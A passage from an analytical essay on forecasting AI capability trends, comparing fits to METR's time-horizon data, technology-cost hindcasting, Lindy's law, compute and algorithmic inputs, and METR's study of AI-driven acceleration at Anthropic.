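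They estimate that the base component passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. Their combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then falls below it. METR's 2019–2025 trend pointed to a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, so models that can do a week's work are above both curves.

The error scores don't show that S-shaped components fit better than exponential ones. The version with sigmoids scored 204 and the version with exponentials scored 2,875. But setting γ₂ close to zero turns the exponential version into a single exponential like METR's, which scored 340. Much of the difference must therefore come from Ge and colleagues fitting their model to successes and failures on individual tasks.

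The paper's June 2025 inflection looks wrong, but the rest of its case mostly holds up. The data available at the time could not rule out a plateau, and several separate advances could have produced what looked like a single trend. Ge and colleagues presented their curves as a plausible alternative and said they were not trying to make a rigorous forecast. They say a forecaster needs to ask whether another advance as large as reasoning will come, and can answer that only with knowledge of the field.

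### Curves that grow faster than exponentially

Growth can also be faster than exponential. Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and any number of them would fit within 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months.

| Doublings | Horizon | Time at a constant 4 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
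|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 hours | 20 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 1,024 hours | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | 1 million hours | 80 months | 35 months |
| 50 | 1 quadrillion hours | 200 months | 39.8 months |

After 40 months the curve is infinite. In the first 16 months, though, it gets only four months ahead of the exponential.

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, drew on a timelines forecast that gave substantial weight to a curve of this kind. A critic who writes as titotal objected that the starting horizon barely affects the result with such a curve. In the example above, the curve would still become infinite after 40 months if it started from one second instead of one hour. Titotal also argued that the forecasters' curve fit METR's earlier data poorly.

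The forecasters replied that their reasons were mainly conceptual. An AI that can do every task a person can do, however long, has an infinite time horizon. If AI will ever reach that level, the doublings must eventually get shorter. They also thought that someone who can handle a one-year project needs few new skills to handle a two-year one. These are good reasons to think the horizon will grow faster than exponentially at some point, but they don't show that the doublings are already getting shorter or that 10% is the right amount.

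Past data don't settle which curve fits better. Going backwards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon, each doubling in the example curve is longer than the last. The curve reaches GPT-4's 3.5 minutes after 22 months and GPT-2's two seconds after 85 months. A constant doubling time of seven months gives 29 and 76 months. The true gaps were 23 and 72 months, so the example curve is closer for GPT-4 and the constant doubling time is closer for GPT-2.

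In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20. A commenter replied that this was strong evidence against *AI 2027*'s faster-than-exponential curve, which showed four hours at the end of 2025. The curve was too high for 2025, when METR put the 80% horizon of what was probably Opus 4.5 at 42 minutes, according to a comment on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. But Naam gives four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, only a few months later than the curve showed.

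The curve has since risen further above the data. Naam writes that in *AI 2027*'s fast scenario, models would by late 2026 be completing tasks that take months. He cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can complete tasks that take 30 to 40 hours. *AI 2027*'s forecasters have updated their projections since 2025.

Another candidate is a hyperbola, h = A/(T − t), which becomes infinite at date T. In Kwa and colleagues' original study, an exponential fitted substantially better than either a hyperbola or a straight line. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that the measure used in that comparison probably understates the pace of progress, because METR requires the same success rate at every task length. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI could match them on very long ones while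 succeeding less than half the time.

The alternative is to find the task length beyond which people do better than the AI. Suppose the AI is ahead on one-minute tasks by 2 units of log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and loses 0.2 units of that lead each time the task doubles in length. The lead runs out after ten doublings, at 1,024 minutes. If the AI loses 0.1 units per doubling, the lead lasts for twenty doublings, or about a million minutes. If it loses nothing, people never catch up and the horizon is infinite.

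A horizon that can reach infinity at an ordinary level of skill will grow faster than exponentially. But the calculation divides by a small difference between two uncertain slopes, so small errors in the slopes produce very large changes in the horizon. The post acknowledges that current values are quite sensitive to how well the human testers did. Using a stronger set of human results moved the estimated date when AI matches people on METR's tasks from early to late 2026.

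### Four curves that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves for AI ability over time to the January data, with GPT-5.2 added. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic bends upwards, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off. The analysis is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a range of plausible values for each unknown and updates that range using the data. It estimates a difficulty for each task instead of treating all tasks of the same length as equally hard.

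All four predicted data left out of the fit about equally well, with scores differing by at most about 6 points. Their forecasts for the 50% horizon differ much more.

| Curve for ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
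| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates seem to be based on all of the roughly 730 hours in a calendar month. The straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months, so it would reach a working month of 167 hours about nine months sooner.

Each interval is conditional on its curve being right. A forecaster who gives the straight line and the quadratic equal weight should expect the 125-year horizon around March 2031 on average, but the forecast should cover the whole span from 2028 to 2033. The saturating curve should get some weight too, which adds a chance that the horizon never gets that long. The data hardly favour one curve over another, so the weights come mostly from what the forecaster believed beforehand.

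The power law curved upwards, so on that curve the data did not support growth slower than exponential. But an attempt to estimate when the horizon becomes infinite returned almost exactly the range of dates assumed at the start, because the data contained no information about that date.

Adding METR's older models brought the scores even closer together, to within about 3 points. It also revealed a kink that none of the smooth curves fits well. A commenter from METR guessed that the straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law would do best over the whole period since 2019.

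Astra's reported horizon slightly favours the curves that bend upwards. If we count back from September 2028 at 4.3 months per doubling, the straight line reaches 40 hours around March 2027, about six months after Astra did. But six months is only 1.4 doublings, or a factor of 2.6, and METR's intervals for single models have been at least that wide.

The same post started a dispute about the 80% horizon. Tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. An AI that succeeds 80% of the time on a typical one-hour task will do worse on one-hour tasks picked at random, because the hard ones lower its average more than the easy ones raise it. The author calculated that this makes the 80% horizon about a tenth as long. Under the straight-line fit, that delays the date of a one-month 80% horizon from February 2029 to October 2030.

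The author first said that METR's method doesn't account for this effect, but withdrew the claim after METR's staff explained that the success curves they fit already include the variation. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected that METR's figures were shorter because its method treats estimated task lengths like measured human times, which makes task difficulty look more variable than it is.

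### Errors in the human times

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) examines how uncertainty in human completion times affects METR's results. METR treats each task's length as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty through the calculation, from the human times to the models' horizons and then to the doubling time.

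Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals became 14% wider, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

If every horizon is off by the same factor of 2.3, the doubling time doesn't change, as METR has noted. But a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling the error shifts every forecast date by about five months, whether the target is a day or a year of work. A 10% error in the doubling time shifts the date more the further ahead the forecast goes, reaching four months after ten doublings of four months each. These checks vary the inputs to an exponential fit, so they don't help a forecaster choose between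 an exponential and a curve that bends on a log scale.

If METR's stronger testers tended to do the harder tasks, their times would make those tasks look too short, and the fitted slope would understate progress. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

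## Estimating how long a trend will last from the record of other trends

Several curves fit METR's data about equally well, so a forecaster who knows little about the causes of AI progress needs other evidence of how long the trend will last. One option is a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new one will go. Many technologies have improved exponentially, and researchers have collected decades of data on some of them.

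### Hindcasting the costs of technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, gathered 10 to 39 years of annual cost data for each of 62 technologies in chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few other fields such as brewing. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting each formula only to data from before a chosen past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. This exposes formulas that match old data closely but predict badly. One of the six had that fault, and they left it out of the final comparison.

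The other five did about equally well. The best was Wright's law, under which cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. Moore's law was close behind. Gordon Moore originally predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, but in these studies Moore's law means that cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

The two laws usually agree because production tends to grow exponentially as well. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, then costs fall by 20% every three years. Their forecasts would differ only if production started to grow faster or slower. Using both therefore gives a forecaster little protection against error. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), when one law's forecast is too high, the other's usually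 is too, and by a similar amount.

Errors grew with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, and their expected error gave a range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range is four times the bottom for 2020 and about 28 times for 2030.

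### A formula for the error

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how fast forecast errors should grow. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes from the previous year's value by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Ordinary regression instead assumes that a technology will return to its trend after straying from it. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

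To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster takes the average of the last m yearly changes, multiplies it by τ and adds the result to the latest value. The variance of the error (its average squared size) is:

variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The formula has two parts because the forecast has two sources of error. The first is the new shock each future year brings, which has variance K², and over τ years these variances add up to K²τ. The second is error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies that by τ².

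Suppose a forecaster has six yearly changes in the time horizon, roughly what METR's data from 2019 to 2025 provide, and K is 0.7 doublings, a value chosen only for illustration. The variance three years ahead is then 0.49 × (3 + 9/6), or about 2.2. The standard deviation is about 1.5 doublings, a factor of 2.8 in either direction.

| Years ahead | Variance from new shocks | Variance from the drift | Typical error in doublings | As a factor |
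|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 3.6 | 12 |

At METR's original pace of 207 days per doubling, the horizon becomes 39 times as long in three years. An error of 1.5 doublings in either direction gives a range of 14 to 110 times. If the shocks are normally distributed, the actual increase should fall within that range about two-thirds of the time.

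Farmer and Lafond checked the formula on 53 technologies, making more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies. Shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction, so they cancel less than independent shocks would. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few data points, which multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 5/3 when m is 6. With corrections for both effects, the typical error in the example rises to 2.7 doublings, and the range becomes 6 to about 260 times.

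Even 0.7 doublings may be too low for K. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also less predictable. The fastest in their data was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved 1.2 times a year on average, with a K of 1.2 halvings. METR's original trend, at 1.8 doublings a year, is faster than any of the 53 technologies, so estimating its K this way means extrapolating Farmer and Lafond's fitted line beyond their data, which gives about 1.4.

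Time horizons are also harder to measure than prices. METR's January interval for Opus 4.5 spans about two doublings. A random-walk forecast estimates drift from the average yearly change, which depends only on the first and last values, so an error in either one directly changes the estimated drift.

Under the formula, forecast errors are smaller when the trend is fitted to a longer window. Using two yearly changes instead of six raises the typical error three years ahead from 1.5 doublings to 1.9, before any corrections. Farmer and Lafond found the same pattern in their hindcasts, where errors kept shrinking as they used more data, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested. This supports fitting METR's trend from 2019 instead of 2024, but only if the underlying pace is steady.

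### Which technologies get into the record

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall. One was nuclear electricity, which had become two to three times as expensive since the first commercial plants. They chose which technologies to drop using each one's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. A technology that improved for a few years and then stalled could have been dropped, which would make trends look more persistent than they are.

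Some records also end too early to show how long the trend lasted. Much of the data on chemicals comes from a book published in 1972. If the cost of making polystyrene stopped falling in 1980, these hindcasts would not include that change. And both studies measure cost, which can keep falling while the product hardly improves.

Even so, nobody has a comparable record for AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes for checking how well its methods are calibrated.

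### Trends called over too early

Sceptics of AI forecasts often say that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), the writer Scott Alexander agrees but argues that this doesn't help predict when the curve will bend. An epidemic, for example, must slow down once most people have had the disease, but it can grow a thousandfold before then.

Alexander gives three examples of forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would bend. He says official forecasts of solar power kept predicting that new installations would level off, but installations kept growing. He says the United Nations also wrongly predicted, repeatedly, that birth rates would stop falling so fast, though he adds that the fall may have ended in South Korea last year. In the third example, Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to METR's data, and later models rose above the curve.

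Solar module prices show how easily a few years of rising costs can be mistaken for the end of a trend. Nagy and colleagues, whose data ended in 2009, noted that solar costs had recently risen because of material costs and other effects. But by 2013 a watt of solar capacity cost $0.82, down from about $1,910 in 1956 (in 2013 dollars). Farmer and Lafond put the average fall since 1980 at about 10% a year, and gave a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

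Alexander chose these examples because forecasters had called the trends over too early, so the examples can't show how often forecasters make that mistake. A sceptic can choose examples of trends that didn't last. *the tables have turned on ai sceptics* cites companies such as Tesla, which grew so fast for a few years that extending the trend would have them take over the whole world economy.

Hindcasts are a better test because they don't depend on which forecasts people remember. If trends usually slowed soon after people noticed them, actual progress would tend to fall short of the forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found no significant shortfall for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Over longer periods, progress was somewhat slower than forecast, though fewer technologies had enough data to test. This supports Alexander, but less strongly than it seems, because of how Farmer and Lafond chose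 the 53 technologies.

### Trends that stopped

Alexander's own example of a ceiling is the airspeed record. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), which ratifies such records, recognised its first in 1906, at 41 km/h. FAI's *R.L. Stephens (USA)* lists a Lockheed YF-12A at 3,331.5 km/h on 1 May 1965. Between those dates, the record doubled about every nine years. FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)* lists the next record, 3,529.6 km/h, which a Lockheed SR-71 set on 28 July 1976. The record rose only 6% in those 11 years, whereas the earlier pace would have more than doubled it. The 1976 record still stood 40 years later, according to FAI's *Eldon Joersz* (2016).

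Alexander says that ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h, though FAI lists the SR-71's engine as a turbojet. He also says that nobody had enough economic or political reason to build something faster. The second explanation is probably more important, because people did build faster aircraft, but of kinds that don't count towards the record for crewed jets. An American rocket plane, the X-15, flew at 7,274 km/h in 1967, and NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached about 10,900 km/h in 2004.

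The record for piston engines levelled off much earlier. It reached 755 km/h in 1939, and the best speed since then in level flight is 855 km/h, only 13% higher after 78 years. The overall record kept growing for another quarter of a century because jets replaced propellers, so a forecaster who correctly predicted that piston engines would stop improving would have been wrong to conclude that airspeed would too.

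Moore's law has a similar history. In Farmer and Lafond's 38 years of data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year. Processor clock speeds also grew quickly but later stalled, while total computing performance kept growing exponentially until at least 2017. Whether the trend had ended depended on which measure the forecaster used.

### The rule that a trend lasts about as long again

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what causes it. For a forecaster who can't do that, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that something will last about as long again as it already has. He gives the example of a geyser with a sign showing when it last erupted. If that was 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, but if it was ten minutes ago, one is quite likely.

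One way to derive the rule is to assume the forecaster encounters the trend at a random moment in its life. That moment has a 50% chance of falling in the first half, when the trend has more time left than it has already lasted, so the median remaining life equals the trend's age.

The same reasoning gives the probability of any other outcome. A trend that is seven years old will end within two more years only if its total life is less than nine years. In that case, more than 7/9 of its life is already over. A random moment falls in the last 2/9 of a trend's life with probability 2/9, or 22%. For a trend of age t and a further period of x years:

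P(ends within x years) = 1 − t/(t + x)

Alexander uses seven years because people usually date the current era of AI progress from 2019, and he reports the same 22%. The chance that the trend ends is 30% within three years and 50% within seven. So the rule doesn't justify confidence that the trend will continue or that it is about to stop.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of this argument at the Berlin Wall in 1969 and later applied it to the survival of the human species. Caves, in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, finds "a grain of truth" in it but denies that it works for everything. The argument is sound when the forecaster doesn't know how old the thing is. *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) explains that once the forecaster knows its age, the forecast depends on how long such things last in total. A 90-year-old is unlikely to live another 90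 years, because we know how long people live.

To use the rule for a trend of known age, a forecaster therefore has to assume something about the lifespans of trends. The assumption that makes it work is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting longer than T years is proportional to 1/T^α. The chance that a trend of age t lasts another x years is then:

P(lasts x more years) = (t/(t + x))^α

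If the exponent α is 1, this gives the same 22% as before. A trend that has lasted seven years then has a one in ten chance of lasting at least 63 more, and a one in a hundred chance of lasting at least 693 more. The chance of such long lives makes the mean remaining life infinite. The median remaining life is seven years, although Alexander says that the trend should continue for that long "on average".

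*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) shows that lifespans follow a power law if the mean remaining life is proportional to age. If a seven-year-old trend had a *mean* remaining life of seven years, α would be 2. The chance of the trend ending within two years would then be 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%, and its median remaining life would be only 2.9 years.

### How much the rule depends on its assumptions

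The result also depends on when the trend began. The table compares three possible starting dates, counting up to 2026.

| Start of the trend | Age | Chance of ending within 2 years (α = 1) | Chance of ending within 2 years (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when deep learning took off | 14 years | 13% | 23% |
| 2019, the start of METR's data | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 2024, when the pace seems to have increased | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

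Alexander calls the 2019 date somewhat arbitrary and says the forecaster should count the time since the trend last changed shape. If the time horizon really began to double faster in 2024, the count should restart there, and the chance of another change within two years is 50%. Someone who thinks the 2024 increase was an artefact of the benchmarks can keep the seven years, but should then also use the slower doubling time, so that the age and the pace describe the same trend.

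Nobody has shown that technology trends have Pareto lifespans. Testing whether they do would require a large set of trends with known beginnings and ends, and the two hindcasting studies don't measure lifespans. Alexander says he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would even mean for AI.

A Pareto distribution implies that the longer a trend has lasted, the less likely it is to end in the coming year. With α at 1, that chance is 33% for a trend that is two years old, 13% at seven years and 7% at fourteen. This could be true if trends differ in how robust they are, because the fragile ones would end early and leave mostly robust ones.

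But some trends become *less* likely to continue as they age because they use something up. For example, after seven years of rapid growth, more than half of households own the product in the first section, so that growth can't last much longer, yet Lindy's law would predict another seven years of it. We can't tell from the trend's age alone whether AI is more like this product or more like the robust trends, because that depends on what the trend needs to continue.

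Alexander argues that people who expect AI to level off soon should either explain their model of AI progress or accept Lindy's law as the default. *the tables have turned on ai sceptics* argues that anyone who extends a trend needs to explain what is causing it and whether the cause will last. Both demands are reasonable. A forecaster without a model can still give the trend a good chance of lasting two more years, but has little basis for choosing between 50% and 87%, the chances in the table for α = 1.

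Finally, a trend can change without ending. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months for another year, and then something changes.

| After the first year | Doublings in three years | Growth in the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9 | 512 times |
| A doubling every seven months | 6.4 | 86 times |
| No further growth | 3 | 8 times |
| A doubling every three months | 11 | 2,048 times |

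Every row except the first counts as a change in the trend's shape, and Lindy's law gives a single probability for all of them combined. But the horizon would be more than ten times as long if growth returned to its 2019–2025 pace as it would be if growth stopped completely.

Adding the Lindy probability to the error formula without adjusting either would also be a mistake, because it would count some of the same uncertainty twice. Farmer and Lafond's data include several technologies whose pace of improvement changed abruptly, and their corrected error range already reflects those changes.

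## Estimating how long a trend will last from its causes

To tell whether a trend depends on something that will run out, a forecaster needs a model of what drives the trend. The main drivers of AI progress are the computing power used to train models, the efficiency of training methods, reinforcement learning, and the computing power used to run the models.

### The inputs to capability

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation it takes to reach a given level of capability. If a new training method reaches the same level with a third of the computation, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of this and other inputs. In their main calculation, algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They also cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has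 grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010.

Multiplying the two inputs gives effective compute. In Epoch AI's data, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If better algorithms help as much as extra computing power does, then:

ECI gain = 6.5 × ln(growth in training compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency)

With growth factors of 4.5 and 3, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year and the ECI gains 16.9 points, a little more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024.

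Steady progress needs exponentially growing inputs because ECI scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute. Going from one unit of effective compute to two adds 4.5 ECI points, but going from two to three adds only 2.6, and from three to four only 1.9. At five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, each doubling takes about 2.2 times as much effective compute as the one before.

The split between the two inputs is uncertain, because researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the part of progress that growth in computing power doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues cite other estimates that efficiency across the whole training process grows 3.5 or 10 times a year. Tenfold growth would add 15 ECI points a year, leaving nothing for computing power to explain.

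Reinforcement learning is part of training, so the formula already includes the computing power used for it. But the formula treats all training computing power as equally useful, and developers have published little about how capability grows with the computing power used for reinforcement learning. Computing power at run time is a separate input, because a model can also do better by reasoning for longer. Figures from 2023 that Cunningham and colleagues cite imply that gaining one ECI point this way takes 16% to 35% more computing power at run time. Matching a five-point gain would multiply the cost of running the model by 2.1 to 4.5, and the user would pay the higher cost on every task.

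### If the growth of computing power halves

Suppose training compute took twice as long to double, so that it grew by a factor of 2.1 a year instead of 4.5. The table shows how long it would then take for the time horizon to grow from 40 hours, roughly Astra's reported horizon, to 2,000 hours, a working year.

| Scenario | ECI points a year | Doubling time of the horizon | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
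|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs grow as before | 16.9 | 3.5 months | 20 months |
| Compute growth halves | 12.0 | 5.0 months | 28 months |
| Compute growth and algorithmic progress both halve | 8.5 | 7.1 months | 40 months |
| Compute stops growing, algorithms improve as before | 7.1 | 8.4 months | 47 months |

In the second row, halving the growth of computing power slows progress by only 29%, because algorithms keep improving at the old rate. The third row may be more realistic, since researchers need computing power to test new methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

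Some methods also help only in large training runs. One study they cite estimated algorithmic progress at 2.5 times a year for the largest models and 1.5 times for small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms help only while computing power grows with them, and capability stalls soon after computing power stops growing. The last row would then be far too optimistic.

### The case for a slowdown

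Money is one possible limit. A company that spends $20 billion a year on computing and triples its spending every year would spend $1.6 trillion a year after four years and nearly $15 trillion a year after six. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI developers' revenue roughly triples each year, with Anthropic's growing faster, but say that most of the developers' money comes from investors. If investors lower their expectations, spending could slow before revenue does. They also cite a 2025 paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker on time horizons under compute slowdowns, which discusses how the size of the economy could limit computing power.

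Developers also need chips, power and sites for data centres. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year, more slowly than the 4.5 times a year assumed above for training runs, so the largest runs need a growing share of the stock. But if the largest run used 1% of the world's chips, it would take about 15 years at those rates before the largest run needed all of them, so the supply of chips isn't an urgent limit. Local opposition to data centres may slow growth sooner. In the first three months of 2026, it led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects.

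The main reply is that AI helps pay for its own growth, because more capable models earn more revenue, which buys more chips to train even better models. METR also saw no evidence inside Anthropic that computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times and it isn't confident in its conclusion. That is a reason to doubt a slowdown in 2027, but it has little bearing on what happens after another three or four years of tripled spending.

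Another argument is that the computing power used for reinforcement learning can't keep growing faster than a developer's total training compute. Suppose its share of the total rises from 1% to 25% in one year, while the total grows 4.5 times a year. The computing power for reinforcement learning then grows more than 110 times that year. The next year it can grow at most 18 times, which would take the entire budget, and after that it can't grow faster than the total. If this one-off expansion caused the faster progress since 2024, progress should slow once the expansion is over.

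*METR Time Horizons* predicted on these grounds that the pace would fall in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown hadn't appeared in the doubling time reported in November, which was about the same as at the start of 2026. The argument could still be right, because developers may not have finished the expansion and may still find much better ways to do reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers are only beginning to learn how to build good training environments, and that AI could help design them.

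### AI that speeds up AI research

The case for acceleration rests on a feedback loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. In a simple version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed, and A is algorithmic efficiency:

improvement in A per year = k × A^r

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, k × A^(r − 1). The constant k sets the initial pace, and r determines how the growth rate changes as A increases. Suppose A starts at 1, growing at 100% a year.

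| A | Growth rate if r = 0.5 | Growth rate if r = 1 | Growth rate if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 100% | 200% |
| 16 | 25% | 100% | 400% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 100% | 800% |

Growth fades if r is below 1, stays exponential if r is 1, and speeds up if r is above 1. If r stayed above 1 forever, A would become infinite in finite time, as in the earlier example of doublings that keep getting shorter.

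Two effects add up to r. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries, which can make the next one easier or harder. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this effect has been well below 1, and steady progress has needed ever more researchers. The second is the feedback through AI, calculated by multiplying the effect of algorithms on capability by the effect of capability on research. The choice of capability scale doesn't change this product, so the earlier doubts about whether ECI points are equal steps matter less here.

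Full automation of research therefore doesn't guarantee acceleration in this model, because discoveries could get harder more quickly than AI gets better at making them. The mathematician I.J. Good was more certain, arguing in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's study is the most detailed evidence so far on whether this feedback is already happening. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

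In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, past data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, the amount of code written, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 staff members. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive.

METR measured Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's version of the ECI. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

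The result depends on which models METR includes. Anthropic earlier reported 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it adds newer, unreleased models (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Zvi thinks the released models alone could be consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Across all METR's analyses of the benchmarks, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

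These differences are large for a forecaster. The table assumes that the earlier pace was 15 ECI points a year and that each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to five points.

| Acceleration | ECI points a year | Growth in the horizon in one year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 8 times |
| 1.1 | 16.5 | 10 times |
| 1.4 | 21 | 18 times |
| 1.9 | 28.5 | 52 times |
| 2.9 | 43.5 | 416 times |

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate progress on other work.

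METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, which removes one explanation for the acceleration. It is much less certain of its estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading of that estimate, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution, instead of about 1.9 times. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

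Staff reported much bigger effects in informal polls. Users of the strongest internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*). METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help (CNA, *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*).

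METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the redactions but accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes him and reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration.

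Zvi thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. It may, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

Training compute is only part of the computing power that developers use for research. A post on Hyperdimensional, by an OpenAI employee giving personal views, points out that AI agents at Anthropic write code, design experiments and produce training data, all of which takes computing power at run time. Developers have greatly increased their use of run-time computing power since METR's earlier period. OpenAI, for example, said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

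Like the economists Imas and Garicano, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes much of the speedup to growing inputs. The argument uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour includes work by people and by AI. If AI doubles the amount of labour and R&D compute stays fixed, progress becomes 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. Doubling the rate of progress without more compute would take 3.5 times as much labour. If the company also doubled its R&D compute, doubling labour would be enough.

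Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting the added compute separately cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. The formula gives a similar figure. If labour and R&D compute grow by the same factor and together explain METR's 80%, labour accounts for 55% of that, or 44% of the acceleration.

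Whether this contradicts METR depends on whether the question is what caused the acceleration or how long it will last. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. But an acceleration that needs R&D compute to keep growing faster is much more vulnerable to limits on money and chips than one that comes from AI labour alone.

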